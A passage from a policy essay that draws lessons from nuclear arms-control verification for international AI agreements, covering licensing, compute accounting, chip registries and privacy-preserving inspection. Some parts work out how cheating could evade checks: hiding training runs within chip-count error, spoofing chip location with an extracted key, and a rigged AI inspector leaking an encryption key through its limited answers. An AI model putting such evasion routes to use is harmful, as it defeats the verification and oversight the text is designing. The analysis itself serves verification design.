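An AI law would also need a rule for which models to cover. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) sets the line at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Within a year, a company could build an equally dangerous model and stay well under the line.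 The 1946 Act could keep the same threshold because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't change from year to year, but an AI law would have to let officials change the number quickly.

The European Union already has some of these powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers apply to American companies because they sell in Europe, but the powers are much weaker against a model that a company uses only in its American offices.

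American law could change in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto, and Trahan may have to go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. Her revised bill would add audits of AI systems that help build new ones. That power would let Washington offer China a limit on that kind of research.

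Licensing looks like the mildest option that would let the leader make a serious promise, and it doesn't require public ownership. In 1954 Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors under licence, and international inspectors have since worked in privately owned nuclear plants in many countries. One of the AI proposals that Hatz reviews, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", makes domestic regulation of frontier AI the first of three commitments that member states would accept. A government that cannot bind its own companies would have little to offer the other members.

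### Government partnership

A government could also work inside the companies. In the atomic programme, the government instead owned the plants and companies ran them. Under the 1946 Act, contractors had to accept frequent inspections and the Commission's security rules. Before a contractor's employees could see restricted data, the Federal Bureau of Investigation had to investigate their "character, associations, and loyalty".

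In an AI partnership, the companies would keep their models, while the government would help guard the weights, test new systems and perhaps supply secure data centres. RAND's researchers doubted that companies could resist the strongest state hackers without such help. The government could start with contracts, which are quicker than legislation, and would gain officials who understand the technology. The Trump administration has taken a small step by ordering a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release.

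The difficulty is that governments and their corporate partners protect each other. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia during a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. According to Lau and colleagues, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to bring him back, and the directors did so 11 days after he left. A government that cares this much about who runs a chip company may hesitate to restrain its AI partners to reassure China. China might reasonably treat a company that works closely with the American security services as part of the American military.

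### A single state project

The strongest option is to put frontier AI under public ownership, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did with fissile material. Inspectors would have one operator to deal with, and the president would directly control the work covered by his promises. Companies would no longer race each other, and the government could stop development with an order to its own employees.

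The Atomic Energy Act shows how long it could take to bring private developers under the regime, even in good conditions. McMahon introduced his bill in December 1945, and the Commission took over in January 1947. That took more than a year, nearly double the current AI lead, even though the government already owned most of the property the Commission received. Taking over AI companies would also require enormous compensation. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned, and that was only part of what the company was worth.

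Security clearances could exclude many of the best people from a state project, since American AI companies depend heavily on researchers from abroad. The June order against Anthropic imposed a similar restriction when it barred the company's non-citizen staff from its newest models. A state project would also look more like a weapons programme and be an obvious target for a rival considering sabotage.

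Public ownership would also bring smaller benefits than it did in 1946. When Congress outlawed private plutonium plants, there was no commercial industry to close. Businesses everywhere now use AI, and anyone can download Chinese models that are several months behind the American ones. If Washington owned the American companies, it could make commitments about the most advanced models, but not about all the less advanced ones.

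A narrower version might copy the Act's exemption for research. The government would own only the very largest training centres, and companies would keep the rest of the business. As with a licensing law, the threshold would have to move with the frontier, but the government would also have to buy a new set of data centres each time.

### What companies can do faster than governments

Private ownership arguably makes the task easier, at least at first, because a company can pause without a treaty. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks to improve its safeguards, and in September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. That month Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and within days Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By comparison, nearly six months passed between Stalin's agreement to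 an atomic energy commission and Baruch's speech.

AI companies also already sell to customers in most countries, so they can offer a new defensive service to a foreign hospital or ministry on the day of release, unless their own government forbids it. Baruch's Atomic Development Authority would have had to build its plants abroad before any other country benefited. Two companies could also share evaluators or agree on how to report incidents even if their governments' wider disputes remain unresolved.

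But companies can reverse these decisions as quickly as they make them, and only some companies take part. The Accord has no Chinese signatories, and a joint American slowdown could violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors. Investors would probably tolerate a two-week pause much better than a six-month one. Anthropic's February change suggests that longer commitments are hard to keep once competitors get close.

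The companies' speed is most useful for experimenting. If their auditors and evaluators spend 2027 learning what they can reliably detect, lawmakers will have evidence on which to base licence requirements. The White House task force that Trump announced in October is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around 1 February 2027, one day after the Accord's companies are supposed to have their first minimum standards.

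## Counting plutonium and counting computing power

A government that has brought its own companies under control still has to convince its rival that they are complying. Nuclear inspectors have a similar task, and they do much of it by counting the uranium and plutonium that could be used in bombs. Several research groups now propose counting AI computing power in a similar way.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

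Material accountancy means checking a nuclear plant's books against measurements to detect missing uranium or plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, divides plants into areas and draws up a balance for each one, usually once a year:

unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 600 kg and ships 590 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If the operator measures only 104 kg, then 6 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or it may never have existed, because the starting stock or the receipts were measured slightly too high.

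The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material matters. This is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for the usual losses in manufacturing. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched, and 75 kg if it is not.

The agency also estimates how quickly a state could turn stolen material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume that the state already has the workshops and has practised with harmless metal. Lyman's paper, discussed below, gives the matching goals for how soon inspectors should detect a loss:

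| Stolen material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

In the top row, inspectors could meet their goal and still discover the theft after the thief had finished the parts.

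Accountancy works best where the material comes in pieces. A power reactor holds fuel in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count, so the amount unaccounted for should be zero, and any discrepancy needs an explanation. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, so inspectors there have to weigh and sample liquids and powders to estimate how much material is present, and they expect a small discrepancy every year.

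### Why a large plant can lose plutonium unnoticed

If a reprocessing plant handles 7,200 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with a 1% error, its yearly balance will typically be off by 72 kg, or nine significant quantities, even if nobody has stolen anything.

Inspectors therefore need an alarm level that ordinary errors will rarely reach. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of years, statistics puts the level at 1.645 times the typical error, or 118 kg. A real loss of exactly 118 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be larger by another 1.645 times the typical error:

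smallest loss reliably detected = 3.29 × 1% × 7,200 kg ≈ 237 kg

That is about thirty significant quantities. If a thief took one, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, hardly more often than when nothing was missing.

The safeguards literature supports this result. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the same formula in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Miller calculated 246 kg, which implies a slightly larger flow of about 7,500 kg. In 2001 the IAEA still expected an error of 1% at such plants.

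Weekly balances would help inspectors detect sudden losses. About 138 kg passes through the plant in a week, so by the same formula they could detect a sudden loss of 4.6 kg. But emptying, cleaning and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so operators instead try to measure the plutonium while it is still moving through the equipment, which is harder. Weekly balances are also less effective against slow theft. Someone who took 150 grams a week would have about a significant quantity after a year, but each week's loss would be much smaller than the typical weekly error of 1.4 kg.

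Large discrepancies have persisted for years at real plants. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for. The operator's instruments could measure the residue only to within about 15%, so the IAEA couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, but the operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The clean-up cost $100 million and took more than two years.

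In February 2005 an audit at Sellafield, a British nuclear site, found 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*, the authorities called this an accounting issue and said the amount was "within international standards". A few months later the public learned that a pipe at the site had leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and that nobody had noticed for eight months. The plant's accountants found the first sign of the leak before any safety instrument did.

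Lyman worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of reprocessing, and he chose cases that make accountancy look bad. None turned out to involve theft, but they show how long an honest operator can take to explain a discrepancy, and a dishonest one could use the same excuses. Members of the team that designed the safeguards at Rokkasho considered "open and full cooperation" the most important reason for their success, but inspectors can't count on that from a state trying to cheat.

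The IAEA has other tools that partly make up for this. Inspectors put seals and cameras on stores of material. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and look for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which can reveal work the operator never declared. After inspectors discovered secret nuclear activities in the early 1990s, the agency drew up an additional agreement in 1997 that gives it more information and access. The agency still promises only credible assurance, not certainty.

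The figures also give some support to the international ownership that Oppenheimer's group proposed in 1946. The people running the plant would no longer have worked for the government under suspicion, though the measurements would have been no better.

### What compute accounting would count

Compute accounting means tracking who holds AI chips and what the chips are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description. It is a RAND working paper that draws on 18 interviews with experts and had not yet been peer reviewed.

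Chips are easier to track than electricity, algorithms or data, which AI development also needs. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up too little space for inspectors to find them. Chips are more specialised, and a large AI project needs thousands of them for months.

In their scheme, companies would declare which large groups of chips they own and what they do with them. Inspectors would then need to establish four things:

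1. The declared jobs really took place as described.
2. Those jobs followed the agreed rules, for instance that a model passed certain safety tests before release.
3. The known data centres did no large undeclared jobs.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over many places.

If all four are true, no large project can have broken the rules. If inspectors are weak on one, a cheat will exploit that weakness, so excellent work on the other three adds little.

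The fourth task resembles counting fuel assemblies in a reactor. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so a good register should balance exactly. The third task is more like the reprocessing plant, because inspectors must estimate how much work the chips did.

Plutonium taken from a plant is still missing at the next inspection, but a chip used for three months in a forbidden training run is back on its rack, looking the same as before. An enrichment plant may be a better nuclear comparison, because an operator could rearrange its centrifuges to make bomb-grade uranium without removing any.

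### Registering and locating chips

A registry could start recording advanced chips as they leave the factory, since only a few companies make them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global registry with a chain of custody that records each sale or transfer of a chip. Their aim, more drastic than most, is a "pause button" that could stop any training run above a set size.

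A registry that recorded only new chips would soon cover most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025. If it tripled again, the registry would cover two-thirds of the total after a year. Inspectors would still have to trace the older chips through sales records or find them.

Inspectors then have to confirm that the chips are at the locations listed in the registry. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a simple method and a technical one. In the simple one, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Inspectors could start at once if states let them in.

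The technical method is for each chip to answer signals from servers in known places. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. A chip can seem farther away than it is by answering late, but it can't seem nearer. The weak point is the secret digital key each chip uses to sign its answers. Someone who extracts the key could answer from a different machine in the right place.

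Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than buildings, because secret data centres may be hard to find and training methods that link distant sites are improving. In their example, sites with 5,000 chips each could combine for one large training run, so exempting small data centres would leave a gap. Inspectors would also have to deal with smuggled chips, and the most determined buyers would already have learned to avoid customs.

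### Checking what the chips did

The easiest evidence to collect about what a data centre is doing is its electricity use. Training a large model draws a lot of power steadily for weeks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 technical methods, rates power monitoring as usable now for spotting large sites. Power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise a false alarm.

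Software that combines several signals, such as power, network traffic and how hard the chips are working, has identified AI training with 95% accuracy. But if training is rare, most of the software's alarms can be false. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It will correctly flag 19 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. The 95% figure also comes from operators who were not trying to fool the software, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators who are.

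Inspectors could instead look at the data that passes between chips. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching recording devices to the network cables and comparing the traffic with what the company declared. A blunter approach would be to limit the connections. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to customers but couldn't support training a large model across many groups. Without seeing any code, inspectors would only need to check that nobody had added a cable.

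The most direct check is to repeat part of the training. A company would regularly save the model's state, along with the data and code. Inspectors would rerun a random sample of the intervals between saves on a computer both sides trust and see whether they get the same result.

The IAEA already has a formula for how many items to check in a store of nuclear material, and it also works for stretches of a training run. For *N* items, of which *D* are false, the sample needed to have at most a probability β of missing all the false ones is

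n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Suppose a company divides a training run into 10,000 stretches and lies about 100 of them, perhaps because it trained on forbidden biological data. With β = 5%, inspectors need to repeat 296 stretches, or 3% of the run. If the run used 32,000 chips, a trusted computer with about 950 chips could repeat them in the time the original run took. If the company saves its work ten times as often, the number of stretches to repeat hardly changes (300), but each is a tenth as long, so 100 chips are enough.

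The formula assumes that inspectors always detect a false stretch when they repeat it. That is optimistic, because AI chips don't always give the same result twice, and a company could design code and data to pass the test. Baker and colleagues list both among the unsolved research problems.

Repeating samples catches an operator who lies about declared work. An operator could also declare everything truthfully, leave out one job, and hope that it disappears in the margin of error. This is the computing version of taking plutonium from a plant and letting measurement error explain the loss. Inspectors would have to estimate from power meters how much computing a data centre did, and subtract the declared work:

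undeclared computing = estimated total − declared jobs

Nobody knows how accurate the estimate would be. The formula for the plutonium plant would apply, with the same factor of 3.29. If the typical error were 5%, the operator of a data centre with 200,000 chips could hide the work of about 33,000 of them. If it were 1%, the operator could hide the work of about 6,600.

### How ready the methods are

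No government checks computing power in this way today. Ansari points out that the rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical way to confirm them. The table combines the readiness ratings from the three main reviews.

| Method | Readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now, one company at a time | Ansari |
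| Inspectors who count chips | Usable now, if states admit them | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews | Need little preparation, but may not work | Baker and colleagues |
| Power monitoring | Usable now to find large sites, not to identify training | Ansari |
| Software that classifies jobs | Usable now with honest operators | Ansari |
| Network devices and repeated samples | Still need research, building and testing | Baker and colleagues |
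| Counters inside the chips | Years of research, then years to spread | Ansari |

The methods that would work best against a hostile state are the least ready. The counters in the last row would record how many operations a chip had performed and could stop it at a limit. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but its counters were built for finding faults, and the owner can access them through ordinary software. One proposal would put 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant counters would take chip companies 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become common enough. The total of five and a half to eight years is 10 to 15 times the present AI lead.

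Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a secure processor that inspectors could attach to existing chips. They think one version could be ready in under two years, though two years would be more than three and a half times the present lead. Ansari adds that time for this work is limited, because only a few companies make advanced chips today and governments will find it harder to require changes once more do.

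In its first months, a regime would rely on company records, visits, power bills and information from insiders. These sources have some value, since a training run on 32,000 chips needs many engineers, and any of them might talk. But a state that can punish their families may keep them quiet. Baker and colleagues consider the effect of whistleblower schemes unclear because it depends on how many people have to know and how loyal they are.

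The IAEA's experience suggests that a regime can start with imperfect methods. The agency never reliably met its goal of detecting a loss of 8 kg of plutonium at the largest plants, yet states still find its inspections worth having. Ansari argues that chips should meet a similar standard, with locks that show when somebody has broken them, since no lock will keep out a determined state. Compute accounting would be harder in one way, though. In the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, the IAEA can inspect only plants that the government has offered for inspection. An AI agreement between them would need inspections of sites they hadn't offered, which neither has accepted for its civilian nuclear industry.

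### Hiding a training run in the world's chips

Take a training run at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, well below its maximum. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it does 3.1 × 10²¹, so the run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

In January 2026 Epoch AI counted chips with the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A 1% error in that count is about 150,000 H100s, enough for four secret runs of this size at once and most of a fifth, or about 19 runs over a year. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives a higher total of 21.3 million for the end of 2025, and a 1% error in that total would be enough for six runs at once.

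One such run would use about 21 megawatts, or about 0.2% of the more than 10 gigawatts that all the world's AI chips draw.

Outsiders' estimates today also have errors much larger than 1%. Epoch AI works from financial reports and analysts' estimates because companies don't publish exact sales. Epoch AI (2026) puts Google DeepMind's computing power at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s. The difference between those two figures would be enough for 46 secret runs. Part of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

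A registry would be far better than these estimates because it would be based on serial numbers instead of company accounts. Epoch AI finds that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the AI computing power it tracks, so inspectors could cover most of it by dealing with them alone. But the remaining 29% of 15 million chips is enough for 135 runs and includes nearly all the Chinese chips.

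A registry would also have to cover very different kinds of chips. The usual conversion into H100s compares only top speeds, and Epoch AI warns that memory, connections and software also matter, so how useful a chip is depends on the job. Nuclear inspectors face a simpler version of this problem with different grades of uranium. The IAEA solved it with a short table of significant quantities, but a table for chips would have to be updated each time a new chip was released.

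### A threshold that does not stay put

Any fixed threshold would loosen as algorithms improve, since the computing needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds a year if Cunningham and colleagues are right. If the world's stock of chips also goes on tripling every year, as it did in 2025, errors in the count matter more and more:

| | Early 2026 | Early 2027 | Early 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
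| World stock, in H100s | 15 million | 45 million | 135 million |
| Chips needed to match a 10²⁶ run of early 2026 | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 |
| Such runs that fit in a 1% error | 4.7 | 42 | 378 |

The growth in chips may slow, and companies could struggle to find enough electricity, so the figures in the last column are probably too high. Even so, by 2028 or soon after, inspectors trying to find a model as capable as today's would be looking for something a medium-sized company could train.

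Baker and colleagues accept this. They think verification can't permanently prevent a particular capability from spreading, and that inspectors should concentrate on the newest and largest systems. Governments would use the time before everyone has such systems to understand what they can do and prepare defences. If governments needed more time, they could agree to limit how many chips factories make, though this would be costly.

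A training run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 320,000 chips for 90 days. That is over 2% of the January stock, so a 1% error in counting chips could not hide even one such run. Inspectors therefore have a good chance of noticing a secret attempt to reach the frontier, but they would probably miss someone repeating what the frontier companies did two years earlier.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest keeping a threshold up to date by having a panel of experts lower it whenever a new model reaches a given level of ability with less computing power than before. The European Commission can already adjust the AI Act's threshold without a full new law. Rival states would have to negotiate each change, and the state ahead in algorithms would know before the other that the threshold had become too loose.

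Inspectors would also have to visit often. A company with 32,000 chips needs 90 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but one with 200,000 could finish in about two weeks if it could use them all efficiently. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium compounds into bomb parts takes about as long. A yearly balance, which is normal for plutonium, would be too infrequent for computing.

Most of what inspectors saw would also be ordinary business, so it would not give the unambiguous danger signal that Baruch's plan offered. Many chips that can train a dangerous model are normally used to answer customers' questions or choose advertisements, and Epoch AI finds that the leading AI laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power. A plutonium plant also leaves traces that inspectors can collect by wiping a wall, whereas a chip gives off only heat, as any computer does. To learn whether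 a computing job was dangerous, inspectors would need to know what it computed, which is the information that companies and governments most want to protect.

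## Inspecting without exposing secrets

Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also expose secrets, which in an AI data centre include model weights, training data and code. This complaint, the intrusiveness objection, was already a problem in 1946.

### Inspection in 1946

Oppenheimer's group began by trying to design an inspection system, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concludes that the facts "preclude any reasonable reliance upon inspection as the primary safeguard" while nations run their own atomic plants. A reactor that made power could also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have had to keep watching for a change of purpose. The group thought a ban backed only by good faith and policing would give rival nations more reason to evade it in secret. The report also rejects outlawing atomic energy altogether, because "an army of inspectors roaming the earth" would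 exhaust people and provide no security.

International ownership dealt with the detection problem but made the intrusion worse, because the Authority's foreign managers would have run Soviet plants, while inspectors would only have visited them.

The Soviet Union objected that inspection could not be reconciled with national security, according to Time. The Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside", according to an American government history published by OSTI. Competent inspectors would have found the Soviet bomb project, and they could also have told American bomber crews where the plants were.

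However, Moscow did not reject inspection outright. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a letter of October 1946 in which Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 9 November Stalin approved Molotov's proposal for "special inspection bodies" within the Security Council system. Because the Soviet Union had a veto there, these bodies would have been safer for Moscow but less useful to other countries. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

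### A floor and a ceiling

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that even honest states have reason to resist inspection, so Soviet secrecy need not have been a sign of bad faith. The shortage of arms agreements is usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat. That can't be the whole explanation, because a state can always prove that it is complying by letting the other side look everywhere. But doing so would also expose secrets that have nothing to do with compliance.

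In their model, state A monitors state B, which may secretly build a new weapon. In any one period the project succeeds with probability λ. The weapon would be worth *G* to B, and trying costs *k*. The deal can give B a reward of up to *S*, which B loses if A detects the project or the weapon appears. If τ is the chance that A detects an unfinished project, B will keep the deal when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

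This leaves out a small discount for later payoffs. If λ is 10%, *G* is 100, *k* is 2 and *S* is 20, τ must be at least 33%. If the weapon is worth twice as much to B, the minimum rises to 89%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

The ceiling on openness, called the security requirement, depends on A's incentive to break the deal. The more A sees of B's bases and factories, the better A would do in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its promise. B can foresee this, so it will refuse to open up that far.

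Both limits can be expressed as the percentage chance that A detects cheating. At 0%, A sees nothing, and at 100%, its inspectors can go anywhere at any time. If the floor is 33% and the ceiling is 60%, any inspection scheme between them suits both sides. If A's satellites and spies already give it a 40% chance of detection, the two can sign a deal with no inspectors. But if the value of the weapon doubles, the floor rises to 89%. Every scheme strong enough to deter B is then above the ceiling, so no deal is possible even if both sides would prefer one.

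Without a ceiling, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting the weapon, because B could simply open up until the floor was met. Coe and Vaynman apply the argument to several historical negotiations:

| Negotiation | What catching cheats required | What it would have exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Spies and newspapers, since the ships took years to build | Nothing new | Treaties without inspections |
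| Armies and air forces, same period | Close inspection, since civilian aircraft and conscripts could quickly go to war | Britain's low stocks of war material | No agreement |
| Iraq, 1990s | Access to palaces and security offices | How Saddam Hussein protected himself | No deal, then war |
| Medium-range missiles, 1980–83 | Inspections "anytime anywhere", as the Americans first proposed | Designs and numbers of permitted weapons | No agreement |
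| Medium-range missiles, 1985–87 | A sensor at one factory, plus limited visits | Much less | The INF Treaty |

Iraq is the most persuasive case because its government went on obstructing inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had concealed those programmes also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

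A failed negotiation is limited evidence that adequate inspection would have exposed too many secrets, because the two governments may never have wanted a deal. The Wilson Center's documents suggest this was the case in 1946. Coe and Vaynman try to distinguish the two explanations by relying on what officials wrote at the time. A 1951 CIA report, for instance, noted that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but disclose more American secrets. Coe and Vaynman's evidence from the Soviet side is thinner.

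### Where AI falls on the ruler

Verifying limits on AI probably requires close inspection. Coe and Vaynman expect a capability to need closer inspection if it is small, quick to produce or hard to tell from its civilian version, and an AI model is all three. Zaidi and Dafoe also list verification among the differences between nuclear technology and AI, because outsiders can detect a nuclear test or a missile deployment without anyone's permission. Another difficulty, according to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), is that states want to curb the military use of such technologies without losing valuable civilian uses.

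It is hard to say how much inspectors can see before they learn too much. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are safer where civilian companies run the sites and a free press reports on them, which describes American AI companies fairly well. But an inspector with full access to a model's weights could copy them, a risk that doesn't arise when inspectors look at a warship. Inspections could also expose other secrets in both the United States and China. Chinese companies might have to show inspectors smuggled chips, while American companies might reveal how few of their chips they use for safety work or which unreleased models they already have.

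Governments could reduce the inside access that verification requires by finding better ways to monitor from outside. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but succeeded later in the SALT I talks, and Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites developed in between. Summerscales describes how satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling eased decades of deadlock over allowing inspectors on Soviet soil.

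AI helps with monitoring because analysts already have more images than they can look at. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, reports that the US satellite intelligence agency has invested in AI for routine image analysis. She suggests AI could track mobile missiles or pick out small nuclear tests in seismic data. Private groups benefit too, since commercial satellite images and data analysis have "done impressive things" for public intelligence, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Emerging Technologies and the Nuclear Weapons Arena*.

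Intelligence agencies use or are developing these tools for their own purposes, but when Vaynman wrote, no arms control agreement explicitly provided for AI analysis. AI analysis also suits frequent events better than rare ones, and treaty violations are rare. For AI itself, satellite images can show a large data centre but not what it computes, and Baker and colleagues count them only as a supplement to other methods.

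### An inspector that forgets

Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a third party that sees everything and reveals only whether a state is complying. This would in principle remove the conflict between verifying compliance and protecting secrets, but each side has to believe that the third party is impartial and that the other side's spies have not infiltrated it. The United Nations inspections in Iraq failed to meet the second condition.

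Human inspectors are hard to trust because the host can't control what they learn. Vaynman notes that a host can decide where an inspector goes and confiscate her notes, but it can't stop her turning her head or find out what she remembers. A host needs what Vaynman calls "demonstrable control", meaning that the monitor collects only what the agreement allows and the host can confirm this.

An AI system could meet this standard better than a person, because engineers can copy it, test it and delete it. An inspection might go like this:

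1. Both governments take a model whose weights they both hold and test it for as long as they like. They record a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the weights.
2. Technicians from both sides examine a computer, load the model onto it and seal it in a room at the host's data centre, with no network connection.
3. The host feeds in its training records, data and code. The model considers only questions from an agreed list, such as whether the company trained on certain biological data or ran the required safety tests before release.
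4. A small separate program lets out one of three answers at a fixed time: "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".
5. Both sides watch the technicians destroy the computer's memory.

The host could still feed in false records, so inspectors would also need to recompute samples of the training run to check that the records are genuine.

The main protection is limiting the inspector to three possible answers, each of which carries at most 1.6 bits of information. If the inspector answers 20 questions a month, it gives away at most 380 bits a year, about as much as 48 letters of text. Kimi K3's weights come to 22.4 trillion bits, so smuggling them out through the answers would take about 59 billion years. But a typical encryption key has only 256 bits, so a rigged inspector could leak one in under a year. The host would therefore have to keep keys and passwords out of the sealed room.

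### Barriers for warheads

Weapons scientists have worked on a similar problem for nuclear warheads. An inspector needs to know that an object is a real warhead, but the measurements that would prove it also reveal its design. Vaynman describes research on information barriers, which aim to remove "sensitive information while providing as much data as possible". In a simple design, a closed box measures the object's radiation, compares it with agreed values and shows the inspector a green or red light.

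The sensor in the INF negotiations worked on the same principle. It stood at a Soviet missile factory and was meant to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without disclosing the technical details of permitted ones. American officials accepted that the Soviets could still hide some violations but judged the risk tolerable.

A zero-knowledge proof lets an inspector confirm that two objects are the same without any machine having to hide a measurement. Suppose radiation passing through a genuine warhead leaves 300 marks at one spot on a detector. The host secretly puts 700 marks there beforehand, and fills in every other spot so that a genuine warhead always brings the total to 1,000. With a genuine warhead, the inspector sees 1,000 everywhere and learns nothing about the design. A fake that left only 250 marks at the first spot would bring the total there to 950.

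The host might prepare a detector so that a fake warhead passes inspection. To guard against this, the host prepares two detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the suspect object and which on a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A host that prepared one detector for a fake has a 50% chance of going undetected in one round, and about a 3% chance over five rounds.

Two features of warhead inspection don't carry over to AI. First, inspectors can compare a warhead with a genuine one, but there is no standard example of a dangerous training run to compare others with. Inspecting a training run therefore requires judging what its data and code are for, which is why inspectors would use an AI model and also why the model will make more mistakes than a radiation counter. Second, the barriers that protect warhead secrets can be simple. Vaynman notes that well-known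 and even outdated technology makes the best monitoring equipment, since both sides already understand its risks. Large neural networks are new, and their risks are less well understood. Negotiators should probably use ordinary software for the questions it can answer and leave only the hardest ones to a model.

### What exists so far

Most of the parts needed for such inspections exist only as plans. Baker and colleagues propose recording devices that would analyse the data they collect without revealing a company's models, data or code to the other side. They rate the chips' own security features as potentially the most precise source of evidence, and some versions are already common because companies use them against hackers.

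| Part of the inspector | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly examined model | Open-weight models that both sides can study | A way to show that a model has no hidden behaviour |
| Sealed hardware | Security features in some AI chips | Tamper-proof enclosures, and small computing centres that both sides can guard |
| Fixed questions | Rules based on computing power or test scores | Evidence that obeying these rules prevents the danger |
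| Limited answer | Sensors and barriers from nuclear arms control | A procedure for disputed answers |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but many of the technologies have not yet been tested against a serious attack. The evidence for these solutions is therefore weaker than it would be if prototypes had survived attacks by experts.

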